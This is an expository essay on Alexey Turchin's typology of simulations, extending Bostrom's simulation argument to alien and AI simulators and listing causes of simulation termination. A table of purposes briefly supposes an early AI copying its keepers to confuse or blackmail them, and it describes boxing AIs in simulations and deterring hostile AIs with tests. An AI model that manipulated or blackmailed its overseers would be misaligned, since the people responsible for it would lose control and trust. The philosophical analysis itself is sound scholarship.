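# Alexey Turchin's typology of simulations and the risk of simulation termination

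## Bostrom's simulation argument and Turchin's extension of it to alien simulators

The simulation argument is a probabilistic argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It starts from the possibility that an advanced civilisation could run computer simulations detailed enough for the people inside them to be conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the power to simulate minds, almost none that reach it simulate their own past, or people like us almost certainly live in a simulation. The third claim alone is the simulation hypothesis, which one can reject while still accepting the argument.

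Alexey Turchin, born in 1973, writes about life extension and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He has worked at the Foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow since 2010, according to Arch Mission's biography, *Alexey Turchin*. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues asked which type of simulation humanity most probably lives in, if it lives in one, and how long such a simulation would keep running. Their answers depend on extending Bostrom's argument, which was mainly about civilisations that simulate their own ancestors, to simulators of any origin, especially aliens.

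### Bostrom's argument step by step

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, so he puts the total for all human thought to date at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (Multiplying his own figures gives about ten times as much, but he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, and the difference doesn't affect his argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only mechanisms that physicists already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. By his estimates, it could simulate all of that thought in one second with a millionth of its capacity. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth, compress the distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail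 only when somebody looks. Bostrom calls a run of this kind an ancestor simulation.

Bostrom next assumes substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons. He needs only a modest form of it, in which a computer would have experiences if it copied the computational structure of a brain in enough detail, say down to single synapses. He doesn't defend this assumption beyond noting that many philosophers accept it, and his argument doesn't work for anyone who rejects it.

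Then comes a count. Let P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to technological maturity (Bostrom's word is "posthuman"), let I be the fraction of mature civilisations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number of runs that each interested civilisation carries out. For every real history there are then, on average, P × I × N simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the simulated fraction F of all observers with human-type experiences is

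F = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose that 1% of a million civilisations reach maturity (P) and that 1% of those run simulations (I), which leaves 100 civilisations running them. If each runs a million simulations (N), there are 100 million simulated histories beside one million real ones, and the simulated share (F) is 100/101, or about 99%. Real people are therefore a small minority even though survival and interest are both rare. For F to fall to a half, P × I would have to be one in a million, and for F to fall to 1%, about one in a hundred million. N could also be far greater than a million, given what one planet-sized machine can do in a second. So either P is close to zero, I is close to zero, or F is close to one, which are the three branches of the argument.

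Bostrom's "bland indifference principle" holds that if a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If you know what percentage of the population carries it and you haven't been tested, your credence that you carry it should be that percentage, however much the carriers differ from everyone else in other ways. He also argues that if everybody bets in line with the principle, nearly everybody wins.

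Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. He claims only that one of the branches holds, and in 2003 he suggested spreading one's credence "roughly evenly" over them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) still gives the simulation hypothesis no more than a "substantial probability" and declines to put a number on it. He reports that people who hear the argument often find it obvious which branch is true but disagree about which one. Evidence that some hazard destroys practically every advanced civilisation would shift credence towards the first branch and away from the other two. If humanity began running ancestor simulations, the first two branches would become much less likely.

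### Simulators of any origin

Turchin and colleagues begin their discussion of alien simulators with Danila Medvedev's 2003 objection that the simulation argument is circular. Medvedev argued that a simulated person can know nothing about the simulators' world, so anyone who concludes from the evidence about computers that they are simulated undermines that evidence. Bostrom replies that if people live in a simulation, the third branch of his argument is already true, and if they do not, the evidence about computers can be taken at face value and the argument still holds. Turchin and colleagues also think that Medvedev's objection fails to refute the argument, but they infer from it that a simulated person has no particular reason to suppose that the simulators are human descendants.

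Without that supposition, they get what they call the Universal Simulation Argument, which has two alternatives instead of three. Either humanity lives in a simulation, or nothing or almost nothing in the universe creates simulations. The second alternative covers civilisations, AIs and even mindless natural processes, and extends to the multiverse if there is one.

Human extinction would then no longer rule out our living in a simulation, because others could simulate humans after humans are gone, or without humans ever having existed. Aliens might reach Earth long after our extinction, find our DNA and recreate us in a simulation. Or Earth might never have been real, and some non-human intelligence might be simulating biological evolution from different starting conditions. Turchin and colleagues compare this with our computer games, which feature magical dragons although our past had none.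 They concede, however, that if human extinction is inevitable, its cause must be very general, which would be evidence that other civilisations are fragile too.

The argument similarly does not depend on human ethics. Our descendants might refuse to create simulated people because those people would suffer, but other civilisations may not share that concern and could still run simulations. Turchin and colleagues guess that such refusals might lower the chance of being in a simulation from 99.999% to 99.9%, though they offer these figures as illustrations, without deriving them. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, 2019), a forum summary of the work, states the thesis most strongly, saying that escaping the conclusion would require all possible civilisations to die out or all the non-human ones to be ethical.

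Turchin and colleagues propose that aliens might run simulations to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody sees any sign of other civilisations in a universe so large and old. Any intelligence that sees no others faces the same puzzle, and theory may not settle it. Xu (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, cites an estimate by Sandberg and colleagues that leaves more than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins. An intelligence with spare computing power could simulate many possible civilisations and see how they turn out. Turchin and colleagues call a simulation run for this purpose a Fermi simulation.

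They also want a reason, independent of anything specific to Earth, to expect simulations to be numerous. They propose a principle called Occam's razor for simulations. Under this principle, many possible worlds could produce any given observation, and the worlds that produce it with the simplest or least computation outnumber the rest. They define a simulation as a world that yields the same observations as another while using less computation than an intelligent observer inside it would expect, so a simulation need not have a maker. They give everyday examples. Most people have seen nuclear explosions in films but never in life, and they see beautiful houses more often in photographs than in person. A computer game draws only the walls that the player is looking at. The sun is an exception because people still see the real one more often than pictures of it, though screen time is changing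 that. As computation gets cheaper, the share of imitations rises.

The examples don't fully support the principle. A film of an explosion cheaply copies how the explosion looks, but nobody inside the film takes it for the world. The step from such examples to simulated worlds with minds in them depends on a further expectation by Turchin and colleagues that at least some civilisations reach a high technological level and have enormous computing power. This is close to Bostrom's own first step. Bostrom's estimates rest mostly on what known physics permits, though Turchin and colleagues describe him as relying on the trend of computer development on Earth. His answer to the circularity objection covers the case in which that physics is itself simulated.

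### What the extension adds

Some of what Turchin and colleagues present as new was already in Bostrom's 2003 paper. One species dying out or objecting to simulations would not block his argument in its general form. Turchin and colleagues restate his first branch as the claim that "we" will become extinct before building the necessary AI, and Bostrom's abstract does speak of "the human species". But his P is the fraction of *all* human-level technological civilisations that reach maturity. He applies this to humanity only afterwards, arguing that if virtually no species at our level reaches maturity, there is little reason to think ours is an exception. The second branch is equally general. He writes that it requires "a strong convergence among the courses of advanced civilizations". Agreement that ancestor simulations are wrong would not be enough, because each civilisation would also have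 to stop its dissenters from running them.

The 2003 formula leaves out simulations that a civilisation makes of beings other than its own ancestors. N counts the runs that a civilisation makes of its own history, and an alien civilisation's ancestor simulations would be full of aliens. The LessWrong post *Simulation Argument errors* argues that the right side of Bostrom's equation counts civilisations of human level, while the left side is about human-type experiences, and that the two match only if all such civilisations have experiences of our type. If most civilisations mature and simulate their past, but humanity is among the few that fail, P and I are both high and there may still be no simulated humans. The post gives the example of a civilisation of swarm intelligences, which could run any number of ancestor simulations without providing evidence about whether we are simulated.

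The extension fills this gap by counting simulations of other civilisations, real or merely possible. Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, makes the same change with less emphasis, adding the "sampling of other possible histories/civilizations/planets" to Bostrom's second branch. Bostrom's own wording partly covered such cases by including "variations" on a civilisation's history. Turchin and colleagues call their change a patch, but it is unrelated to the one in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011), which corrects a mathematical slip in the formula. The original formula did not allow for the possibility that civilisations which never run simulations might have far larger populations than those which do.

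Bostrom accepts that humanity might live in a simulation whose makers are more like aliens than like us. He limited his argument to ancestor simulations because he thinks the method is more solid there, and he doubts that any principle of indifference applies across observers who differ greatly.

The size of the universe also matters less than Turchin and colleagues suggest. They write that many different approaches to simulation will exist somewhere in an infinite universe, but so will infinitely many unsimulated civilisations, and the argument depends on the proportion that are simulated. To deal with this, they suggest counting only within the observable universe. Bostrom suggests drawing an ever larger sphere around the computer running our simulation, in base reality (the world that is not itself simulated), and finding what value the fraction of simulated observers inside it approaches.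 With either method, the argument works only if simulators are reasonably common, not if just one exists somewhere.

### The dilution problem

Including aliens among the possible simulators raises a new difficulty. A civilisation that simulates its own past always produces people like its ancestors. Aliens with a general interest in civilisations would simulate a great many possible ones, few of which would resemble ours. Alien simulations may therefore seem to have little bearing on us.

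Whether that is right depends on which civilisations the aliens choose to simulate. The earlier example had a million real civilisations and 100 million simulated histories. This time, the simulations are of other civilisations instead of ancestors. If nature produces a thousand equally common kinds of civilisation, including ours, then 1,000 of the real civilisations are of our kind. If the simulators cover the same thousand kinds evenly, 100,000 of the simulated ones are too, and about 99% of the people in our position live in simulations. This is the same share as before, because our kind is as rare among real civilisations as among simulated ones.

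Now suppose that only one run in a million goes to our kind, because the simulators find other kinds more instructive or spend most of their effort on civilisations that nature never produces. That leaves 100 simulated civilisations like ours against 1,000 real ones, and the figure drops to about 9%. In general, the odds of being simulated are the number of simulations per real civilisation, multiplied by our kind's share of the simulations and divided by its share of nature. (This assumes that nature does produce our kind. If Earth never existed in any reality, everybody like us is simulated. But a world with fossils and a long evolutionary record at least looks like the natural sort.)

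So the simulators' purpose matters a good deal. Somebody who wants to know how common various civilisations are has a reason to sample them in their natural proportions. So does an alien species imagined by a commenter under *Simulation Argument errors*, which comes from another galaxy and runs war games to learn what competition it will meet in the Milky Way. An intelligence that tries out combinations of evolutionary parameters has no such reason. Turchin and colleagues mention both surveys and experiments but do not separate them. Sampling in natural proportions is also in some tension with their razor. The sure way to do it is to start each run before life takes hold and see what evolves, which takes a lot of computation. Starting from a ready-made civilisation takes less, but then the simulators must already have a good idea of which civilisations are common.

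In a later essay in *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) give the aliens a more definite plan. The simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns all the resources it can reach to some goal of its own, and it runs simulations to learn what rival AIs it will meet as it expands. It uses roughly natural sampling of the kinds of AI that evolved life tends to produce, but deliberately gives extra runs to two kinds of civilisation. It favours those that arose early, since their AIs will hold more of space, and reckless ones, since AIs that escape their makers' intentions are more varied and need a larger sample. These extra runs make the favoured kinds more likely to be simulated and the rest less likely. Miller and Turchin place humanity among the favoured because we seem to be early and are building AI recklessly.

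Others have addressed the difficulty directly in the comments on Katja Grace's essay *are we so good to simulate*. One reply is that if our universe, out of so many possible ones, is simulated, it must be of a kind that simulators favour. That is true, but it assumes that we are simulated, so it cannot help to show that we are. Another commenter guesses, with little confidence, that perhaps half of all simulations for science or for bargaining between distant civilisations would match our rough situation, with powerful AI not far off and present decisions likely to shape it. This widens "our kind" to include any civilisation close to developing such AI, whatever its members are like, so few runs are wasted. But the indifference principle must then apply to minds that may have very little in common with ours, and Bostrom doubted that it applies in such cases.

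## The kinds of simulation and which is most probable

How often simulators run a world like ours depends on what they want from it. Turchin and colleagues therefore sort simulations mainly by purpose and guess how many runs each purpose would take. They assume that your chance of living in a given kind of simulation is proportional to the number of runs, and that a simulated person counts for as much as a physical one. (They also float a rival view, on which a mind counts for more if computing it takes more energy, but they set it aside here.)

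Many of the purposes involve superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the "singularity" (the moment when an AI starts to improve itself). One involves measure, the weight a copy of a mind gets when you estimate how likely you are to be that copy.

| Purpose | What the simulators want | Guessed number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confining an early AI | To keep it in a virtual world where it can do no harm | Tens to thousands |
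| Confusing an early AI's keepers | The AI copies its keepers so that they cannot tell whether they are the originals, perhaps to blackmail them | Tens to thousands |
| Finding human values | To set up the conditions in which human values appear, instead of writing the values down | A few |
| Training data | To generate material for a new AI to learn from | Not very many |
| Singularity simulation | To learn what kinds of superintelligence civilisations create, and to deter hostile ones | Perhaps trillions |
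| Fermi simulation | To learn how often civilisations arise and perish | Many, with no figure |
| Social history | To rerun history from different starting conditions | No figure |
| Problem-solving | To have simulated people do scientific work | No figure, and probably an inefficient method |
| Resurrection simulation | To recreate the dead and give them an afterlife | Possibly one |
| Entertainment | Games and stories for advanced beings | No figure, but the majority if present trends continue |
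| Control of measure | To make most copies of a mind live where the simulator chooses | No figure, but large by design |

Only one row has a very large number, and it comes from an unusual scheme in which humanity promises now that any benevolent AI it builds later will simulate every potentially hostile AI. A hostile AI could then never be sure whether it was in the real world or in a test, and might leave people alone for fear of the consequences. The number is in the trillions because making all possible hostile AIs uncertain in this way takes a great many runs. Learning what AIs civilisations create should take far fewer. Each test needs the hostile AI and some people for it to threaten, but it doesn't obviously need to simulate the decades beforehand, which the simulator could supply as records and false memories. So trillions of tests would not necessarily include trillions of simulations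 of the early 21st century.

An earlier version of Turchin's classification estimated that any advanced AI, friendly or not, would run at least several million Fermi simulations to solve the Fermi paradox and work out which other AIs it might meet. The 2019 paper omits this figure and treats the study of other AIs as a separate purpose.

### Size, cost and makers

A simulation might cover a whole universe or a single person's experiences, and might last trillions of years or a fraction of a second. Turchin and colleagues estimate that computing every atom in the observable universe at normal speed could take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. Even using the highest figure for a mind, one complete universe would take as much computation as 10⁶⁰ minds. Nobody inside a simulation can tell whether either amount is a lot for the simulators, but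 Turchin and colleagues use their razor to argue that simulations needing less computation are likely to be more numerous. Bostrom agrees, since the same computing power can run vastly more simplified simulations than complete ones.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would put you in a simulation of one person that lasts one moment. Turchin and colleagues recognize this problem and require that the simulation at least support consciousness and let you do the mental tasks you ordinarily do. This requirement excludes a world made only of mindless characters, but it less clearly excludes a single conscious minute with false memories.

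The possible makers of a simulation listed in the paper include dreaming humans, novelists, aliens, gods and people who are themselves simulated. The most likely maker, according to the paper, is a superintelligent AI, though we may be unable to guess what kind. The simulated world might copy a real past, represent a civilisation that could have existed, or be pure fantasy. It might also be physical, like the stage set in *The Truman Show*. A civilisation that spans a galaxy could build millions of habitable planets without letting their inhabitants know who runs them.

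Simulations could also exist without a host. A random fluctuation in empty space might produce a computer that happens to run a world with people in it. Turchin and colleagues decline to estimate how probable this is.

They also allow that many simulated people may have no experiences. Some could be "non-player characters", the video-game term for figures that follow a program, and others could behave exactly like us without being conscious. If simulating consciousness takes a lot of extra resources and is of no use to the simulators, most simulations will leave it out, and anybody who is conscious then has a reason to think they are real. They reply only that consciousness may arise from the computation without extra resources.

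### The answer, and how well it fits together

Turchin and colleagues very tentatively conclude that the most probable simulation is centred on an observer, needs few resources, and is set in a possible history close to the singularity. Its purpose would be science or entertainment, or perhaps resurrection combined with control of measure. In their closing pages, they rank Fermi and singularity simulations first.

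The period a simulation depicts depends mostly on its purpose. Somebody studying how civilisations perish or build superintelligence would concentrate on the period when that happens, and a game designer might find the same period the most exciting. The paper adds an argument from nested simulations, which are simulations run by simulated people. A simulated 23rd century might run thousands of 22nd centuries, and each of those might run thousands of 21st centuries, so millions of simulations would be set in our time. The chain stops here because we cannot yet run such simulations. But according to the paper, nested simulations are probably rare because they are so complex, so this argument is weak.

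The other features are harder to combine. Simulating one person takes little computing power, but it reveals little about how a civilisation ends unless that person affects the outcome. The paper's solution is to simulate in detail only the people who could make a difference, and everybody else roughly and only when needed. That could suit a Fermi or singularity simulation, but a resurrection simulation must give as many people as possible a full mind. The paper's list therefore describes several rival candidates, and because most of the run counts are missing, ranking them depends more on judgement about motives than on calculation.

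### What your own position might reveal

Turchin and colleagues think that your place in the world can be evidence about whether you are simulated and why. They compare this to dreaming. People win a million dollars far more often in dreams than in waking life, so someone who seems to have just won has some reason to suspect they are dreaming. Similarly, simulators prefer to simulate interesting people at interesting moments, whereas most moments in reality are ordinary ones in ordinary lives.

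Simulations run for different purposes would leave different clues. A life like that of the Count of Monte Cristo suggests a simulation made for entertainment, while being close to the people who may build the first superintelligence suggests a singularity simulation. A resurrection simulation should look just like your real life until you die, but according to the paper, you are more likely to be in one if you have asked to be resurrected or kept detailed records of yourself.

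This reasoning requires that some simulations give minds to only a few key people, as Bostrom explains when he asks what Elon Musk should believe. Such people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience, so somebody like Musk would have an extra reason to suspect he is in a simulation. If every simulation gave everybody a mind, famous people would be as rare inside simulations as outside, and fame would not be evidence of being in one. Bostrom calls the theory behind this kind of inference "murky". Turchin and colleagues add that the rest of us can infer almost nothing from Musk's position, and that people overrate how special they are. They would discount any claim to be special that lacks an independent measure, such as extreme wealth.

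They also admit to a reference-class problem, that of deciding whom to compare yourself with. They estimate that about 1,000 people work to reduce existential risk. Among eight billion people, belonging to that group is a one-in-eight-million coincidence. But they hold that you should compare yourself only with people who could wonder whether they live in a simulation, which rules out a 17th-century peasant, for example. If a million people are interested in the simulation argument, including all of the 1,000, the coincidence is one in a thousand, which is still striking. If only 5,000 are, it is one in five and hardly needs explaining. Nobody has counted the people interested in the argument, and they overlap heavily with those working on existential risk, because people who worry about existential risk tend to read about simulations.

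### Suffering and indifferent simulators

Turchin and colleagues argue that if kind simulators refuse on ethical grounds to simulate people who would suffer, only indifferent or cruel ones will do so. Our world contains children dying of cancer, so if we are in a simulation, whoever runs it probably doesn't care much about human suffering.

This argument is logically sound, but it also makes some of the simulations on the paper's own list less plausible. The resurrection simulation needs a kind host, and so do the trillions of tests meant to deter hostile AIs. To keep kind hosts plausible, the paper suggests that they could switch off a person's experience whenever pain passed some threshold and leave a pale, false memory of it. The dying child would then appear to be in agony but feel nothing. This doesn't explain milder pain, which people can observe in themselves. When a similar suggestion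 came up in the discussion under Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality*, one participant with chronic low-level pain replied that the whole Andromeda galaxy might be fake, but that their own suffering was as certain to them as their own consciousness.

### Resurrection by simulation

Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes how a resurrection simulation would work, in six steps:

1. An advanced AI collects everything that survives about the past, including writing, video, brain scans, DNA and whatever microscopic archaeology can recover.
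2. It runs human history from known starting conditions and steers the run towards known results. Homer, for example, must write the *Iliad*.
3. Whenever somebody in the simulation dies, it records the state of that person's mind.
4. It skips unbearable suffering and computes only the after-effects. The threshold is high, at about the level of burning to death, so most lives never reach it.
5. At the end of the run it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
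6. It moves these minds into a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first match their religious expectations, and gradually teaches them where they really are.

Turchin thinks it more efficient to simulate all of humanity than one person at a time. One life involves hundreds or thousands of other people, whom the AI would have to simulate anyway, and a single piece of evidence can bear on many minds. For example, everyone who lived in a town with a tower knew about the tower. He estimates that a civilisation that commands the energy of one star has enough energy to do this. All of this assumes that a good enough copy of you is you, which he thinks is probably true if there are no souls.

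The main difficulty is lost information. No archive will show whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, and most people who ever lived left almost no record. Turchin starts from Paul Almond's idea of filling a blank brain-scan file with random digits from a quantum device. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, so every possible mind would be recreated in some branch. But a mind might take up 10¹⁵ bytes, and the chance of a given branch producing the right one is less than one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁵. Almost every branch would produce gibberish or a damaged mind.

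Turchin's remedy is to use randomness only to fill the gaps, and to apply it to the life history instead of directly to the mind, so that memories and character develop together. In his example, Bob wants his dead friend John back but remembers only that his surname was Smith or Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin to decide. Smith returns in half of the branches and Simpson in the rest, so the real John, who was a Smith, seems to have lost half his measure. But in another universe, an identical Bob who has lost a John Simpson tosses the same kind of coin. Across both universes, the halves add up to the full measure of Smith and of Simpson.

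The scheme works only if the other universe exists and the other Bob cooperates. Even then, our Bob may live forever with someone else's friend instead of his own. Turchin accepts that many-worlds may be false, and advises people to keep recording their lives so that there are fewer gaps to fill.

The resurrection simulation should rank near the bottom under the paper's rule of counting runs, because one run may be enough. The paper still lists it among the most probable simulations because a benevolent AI might fear that other AIs will also simulate the dead, for experiments or torture. The benevolent AI could then devote enough resources to its own version to make that the one in which people most probably find themselves.

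### A paperclip maximizer looking for rivals

*Our Reality* leaves out benevolent simulators and considers a paperclip maximizer that runs simulations to work out whom it might meet. Turchin's earlier classification already included this motive. Miller and Turchin argue that the AI would start by simulating evolved species, because evolved minds vary much less than possible AIs do. It would use the results to decide how much of its resources to put into weapons. If distant AIs can infer each other's values, they might avoid wars or begin trading before they make contact. An AI with thousands of galaxies could run a great many simulations with a tiny share of its resources.

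The simulating AI would not need to run the simulated superintelligence, which could be dangerous and which other AIs might regard as a hostile act. It would be safer, and take less computation, to simulate its makers and infer what they would build. If so, most observers in these simulations live shortly before the singularity, as we seem to.

The hypothesis explains suffering easily, because such an AI has no interest in whether we suffer. It also explains the course of history better than the entertainment hypothesis does, since plots break off and atrocities continue with no audience to please. People who play historical games usually choose to be kings, which most of us are not. For this reason, Miller and Turchin tell Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to believe the hypothesis less. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They count the complexity of our world as evidence because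 a faithful model would need it, but they also count the simplicity of its physical laws because it would save computation. They admit that these two points are in tension.

Jaan Tallinn proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Why Now?*, a 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit. He suggested that superintelligences would simulate one another's origins as efficiently as they could. This raises a puzzle, because if the simulations are efficient and the number of simulated people keeps growing until the singularity, most of those people should find themselves a fraction of a second away from it, rather than years or decades.

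Miller and Turchin list eight ways in which they might be wrong. Superintelligences may be able to predict each other from game theory alone, or the AI may be able to estimate what its rivals are like without simulating anyone. It may conclude that intelligence is so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that it will never meet a rival. Efficient simulations may contain no conscious observers. Other simulators may run far more simulations of people like us, or an infinite universe may make the proportions meaningless. Finally, we may not be in a simulation, or we may never build a paperclip maximizer.

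Commenters under the essay proposed other simulators. One pointed out that an AI with good values would also want to know about its rivals, so paperclip maximizers aren't the only AIs with this motive. Another doubted that humans could invent a superintelligence that the simulating AI had not already thought of, and thought it more likely that a civilisation stuck on philosophy was simulating others to see how they approach it.

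A third commenter used poker to explain how an efficient researcher would choose what to simulate. To test a playing strategy, you could deal 100,000 opening hands and play each a hundred times. You would then play the 10,000 hands whose results varied most another thousand times each, because you would learn nothing more from the rest. Simulators who worked this way would devote most of their runs to moments when history could go either way. The commenter's example was the bullet that missed Donald Trump by half an inch. This gives a researcher a reason to simulate eventful periods more, but real history also has close calls, and people remember them better than uneventful days.

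The most serious objection in the thread is that the simulators would not need so much detail. Engineers do not simulate an aeroplane molecule by molecule, and an AI simulating us only to learn what sort of AI humans would build should not need butterflies, or perhaps even conscious people. Leaving them out would let it run many orders of magnitude more simulations. Miller and Turchin's defenders answered that we have no evidence of being simulated in molecular detail, since a dream can convince us with much less. One of them argued that most of the computation goes to running brains, and that the AI could reduce it further by giving full minds only to the key decision-makers.

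These replies address the butterflies but not the people. They show that conscious simulations could take few resources, but the objection is that unconscious ones would take even fewer and might serve the same purpose. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad expects large social simulations without conscious minds to outnumber those with them, even if simulated conscious minds come to outnumber humans. His forecast covers human technology over roughly the next century, so it is only loosely relevant to an AI with thousands of galaxies. The hypothesis could also still be true if most simulations contain no conscious people. If an AI runs a trillion simulations for each real civilisation like ours, and one in a million contains conscious people, there are still a million simulations with conscious people for each real civilisation. But the AI would need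 some reason to include conscious people even that often. One possible reason is that predicting people's decisions accurately requires reproducing the processes that make them conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true.

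## Why Turchin expects most simulations to end soon

A simulator with a purpose has little reason to keep a simulation running once it has served that purpose or requires too many resources. Turchin and colleagues therefore expect our simulation, if we live in one, to end within tens to hundreds of years. Their reasons build on those of earlier writers who worried about termination.

### Earlier warnings

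Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed the shutdown of our simulation third among the sudden ways intelligent life from Earth might go extinct. He put it behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war, and ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. The simulators might end the simulation because of something people do, or for reasons that have nothing to do with us.

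Bostrom's 2003 paper also gives a reason to expect shutdown just before a simulated civilisation reaches technological maturity. A mature civilisation could run ancestor simulations of its own, and the computers in base reality would have to do all of that work too. If simulating even one such civilisation takes too much computing power, the simulators will stop the run before that point. Being in a simulation would otherwise be fairly good news, since it makes it less likely that nearly all civilisations die out early. But if simulators always stop before maturity, we should hope for the second branch of Bostrom's argument, in which mature civilisations don't run ancestor simulations.

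In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene describes two dangers. The first comes from running ancestor simulations. A computer that simulates itself running the same simulation never finishes, and programmers usually terminate such programs. If we set our ancestor simulations to stop before the people inside could start their own, we would have evidence that somebody had set ours to do the same. Allowing a few levels of nested simulation wouldn't remove the worry, because ours might be the last level allowed. Simulators could instead make such computers impossible to build in the simulated world, but that world would then be a poor model of real history.

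Greene illustrates this with Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will simulate her past life millions of times with small variations. The program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run her own copy of it. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one for and against running the program, so they will probably decide as she does. If Margaret decides to run it, she should conclude that she is probably one of the simulated ones and about to die. If she decides against it, for reasons the real Margaret would share, there are no simulations and she is real.

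Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, and under it Margaret should leave the program off. Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects. It may give her no stable answer, because her estimate of the danger rises as she becomes more inclined to run the program and falls as she becomes less inclined. Greene thinks running it would be irrational, and that humanity should start from the same reasoning when it considers ancestor simulations.

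Turchin and colleagues reply that this reasoning is weak if the simulators are aliens. Margaret's choice is evidence about her simulator because her simulator is another Margaret. Our choices would tell us much less about a completely non-human intelligence. One could still argue that all rational agents reason alike about this decision. Turchin and colleagues answer that some simulators in an infinite universe will take the risk anyway. Their reply weakens Margaret's inference but does not affect Bostrom's point about computing power, because alien simulators would still have to supply it for any simulations that we ran.

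Greene's second danger comes from experiments that test whether we are simulated. Some physicists have proposed looking at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a computer. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which looked at errors that radiation causes in computer memory. The error rate fell when the computer was in a shielded underground bunker. Moving the computer within our world would not affect errors caused by radiation in the simulators' world, so these errors seem to originate in ours.

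Greene compares experiments that test whether we are simulated to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Finding no signs of a simulation is only weak evidence that we are not in one, because a good simulation would show none. Finding signs could change the course of our history so much that it no longer helped the simulators study their own, and they might end the simulation. He sees less danger in philosophical discussion, since people in base reality would have the same discussions.

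### Ten causes of termination

Turchin and colleagues list ten causes in what they consider a rough order of probability, without giving figures. The causes fall into five groups.

| Why the simulation ends | Causes, with their rank in the list |
| --- | --- |
| Cost | The simulation needs more computing power than is available (1). A new superintelligence inside it starts running simulations of its own (2). |
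| Task completed | The simulators have what they wanted (6). Everyone inside has died, or all natural processes have stopped (9). |
| Modelled catastrophe | The run reaches the disaster that it was set up to study (3). |
| Spoiled illusion | Errors or viruses build up until the simulators have to restart (4). The people inside discover that they are simulated (5). |
| Accident or threshold | Something like a power cut happens in the simulators' world (7). A simulation above ours ends (8). We cross a limit that we don't know about (10). |

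For the people who die in a modelled catastrophe, the result is the same as termination, even though the computer could go on simulating an empty Earth. Such a catastrophe is more likely in Fermi simulations because their makers choose starting conditions that could lead to one, such as a nuclear arms race between two powers.

The unknown limit might be moral, such as a certain amount of suffering, or technological, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Turchin and colleagues expect many possible limits to arrive at about the same time, probably in the 21st century, because progress is accelerating. Others, such as travel to the stars, could be much further off.

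In their forum summary, Turchin and colleagues reduce the list to three events and expect at least one of them soon: the simulation models a global catastrophe, it reaches a goal that probably concerns the origin of AI, or a new AI starts running nested simulations that require too much computing power.

### Why overload comes first

Turchin and colleagues rank overload first because they think it follows from the simulation argument itself. If advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulations, a simulated civilisation that becomes advanced will do so too, and so will the civilisations it simulates. Turchin and colleagues expect this to begin shortly after the first superintelligence appears. A simulator studying the singularity would also have its answer at about that time. Stopping earlier would lose the most interesting data, and the computing power needed would grow enormously if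 the simulation continued.

They also suggest that ordinary computing could overload a simulation that leaves out most fine detail. They estimate that the Bitcoin network performed about 10²³ operations per second in 2019 and think a simulator could not easily approximate its calculations. Bostrom agrees that simulators may have to represent our computers down to individual logic elements, since people can check the results, but he thinks this would take a negligible amount of computing power.

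Even on Turchin's lowest estimate for one brain, simulating eight billion brains takes 8 × 10²³ operations per second, so Bitcoin would have added at most an eighth to the computation required. His planet-sized computer could run ten billion billion Bitcoin networks at once. Nested simulations are more dangerous because their number has no obvious limit. Greene likewise argues that even a huge computer that proves theorems needs a limited and predictable amount of computation, while the amount needed for simulations that produce further simulations is neither limited nor predictable.

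Critics have objected that some simulations take the same amount of computing whatever happens inside them. In the Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. If the program updates every cell at every step, a complicated pattern takes about as much computing as a simple one. A simulation that computed every atom might work the same way, so that nothing its inhabitants did could overload it. The reply is that such simulations would need an enormous amount of computing from the start, so few would exist and we are probably not in one.

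Critics also say that simulators could fake Bitcoin mining by replacing each mining computer with a box that calculates nothing and, after a realistic delay, outputs an answer saved from an earlier run. Defenders of the overload argument reply that the calculations depend on people's transactions, which would differ between runs. But if the simulators replay one fixed history, the transactions are the same each time and the saved answers still work. Faking the results of a superintelligence's own simulations would be harder if the simulators wanted to know what it would do with those results.

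Simulators short of computing power could also run our world more slowly without anyone inside noticing. The same amount of computation would be spread over a longer time, so this would help with a temporary peak in demand but not if the number of simulations kept growing.

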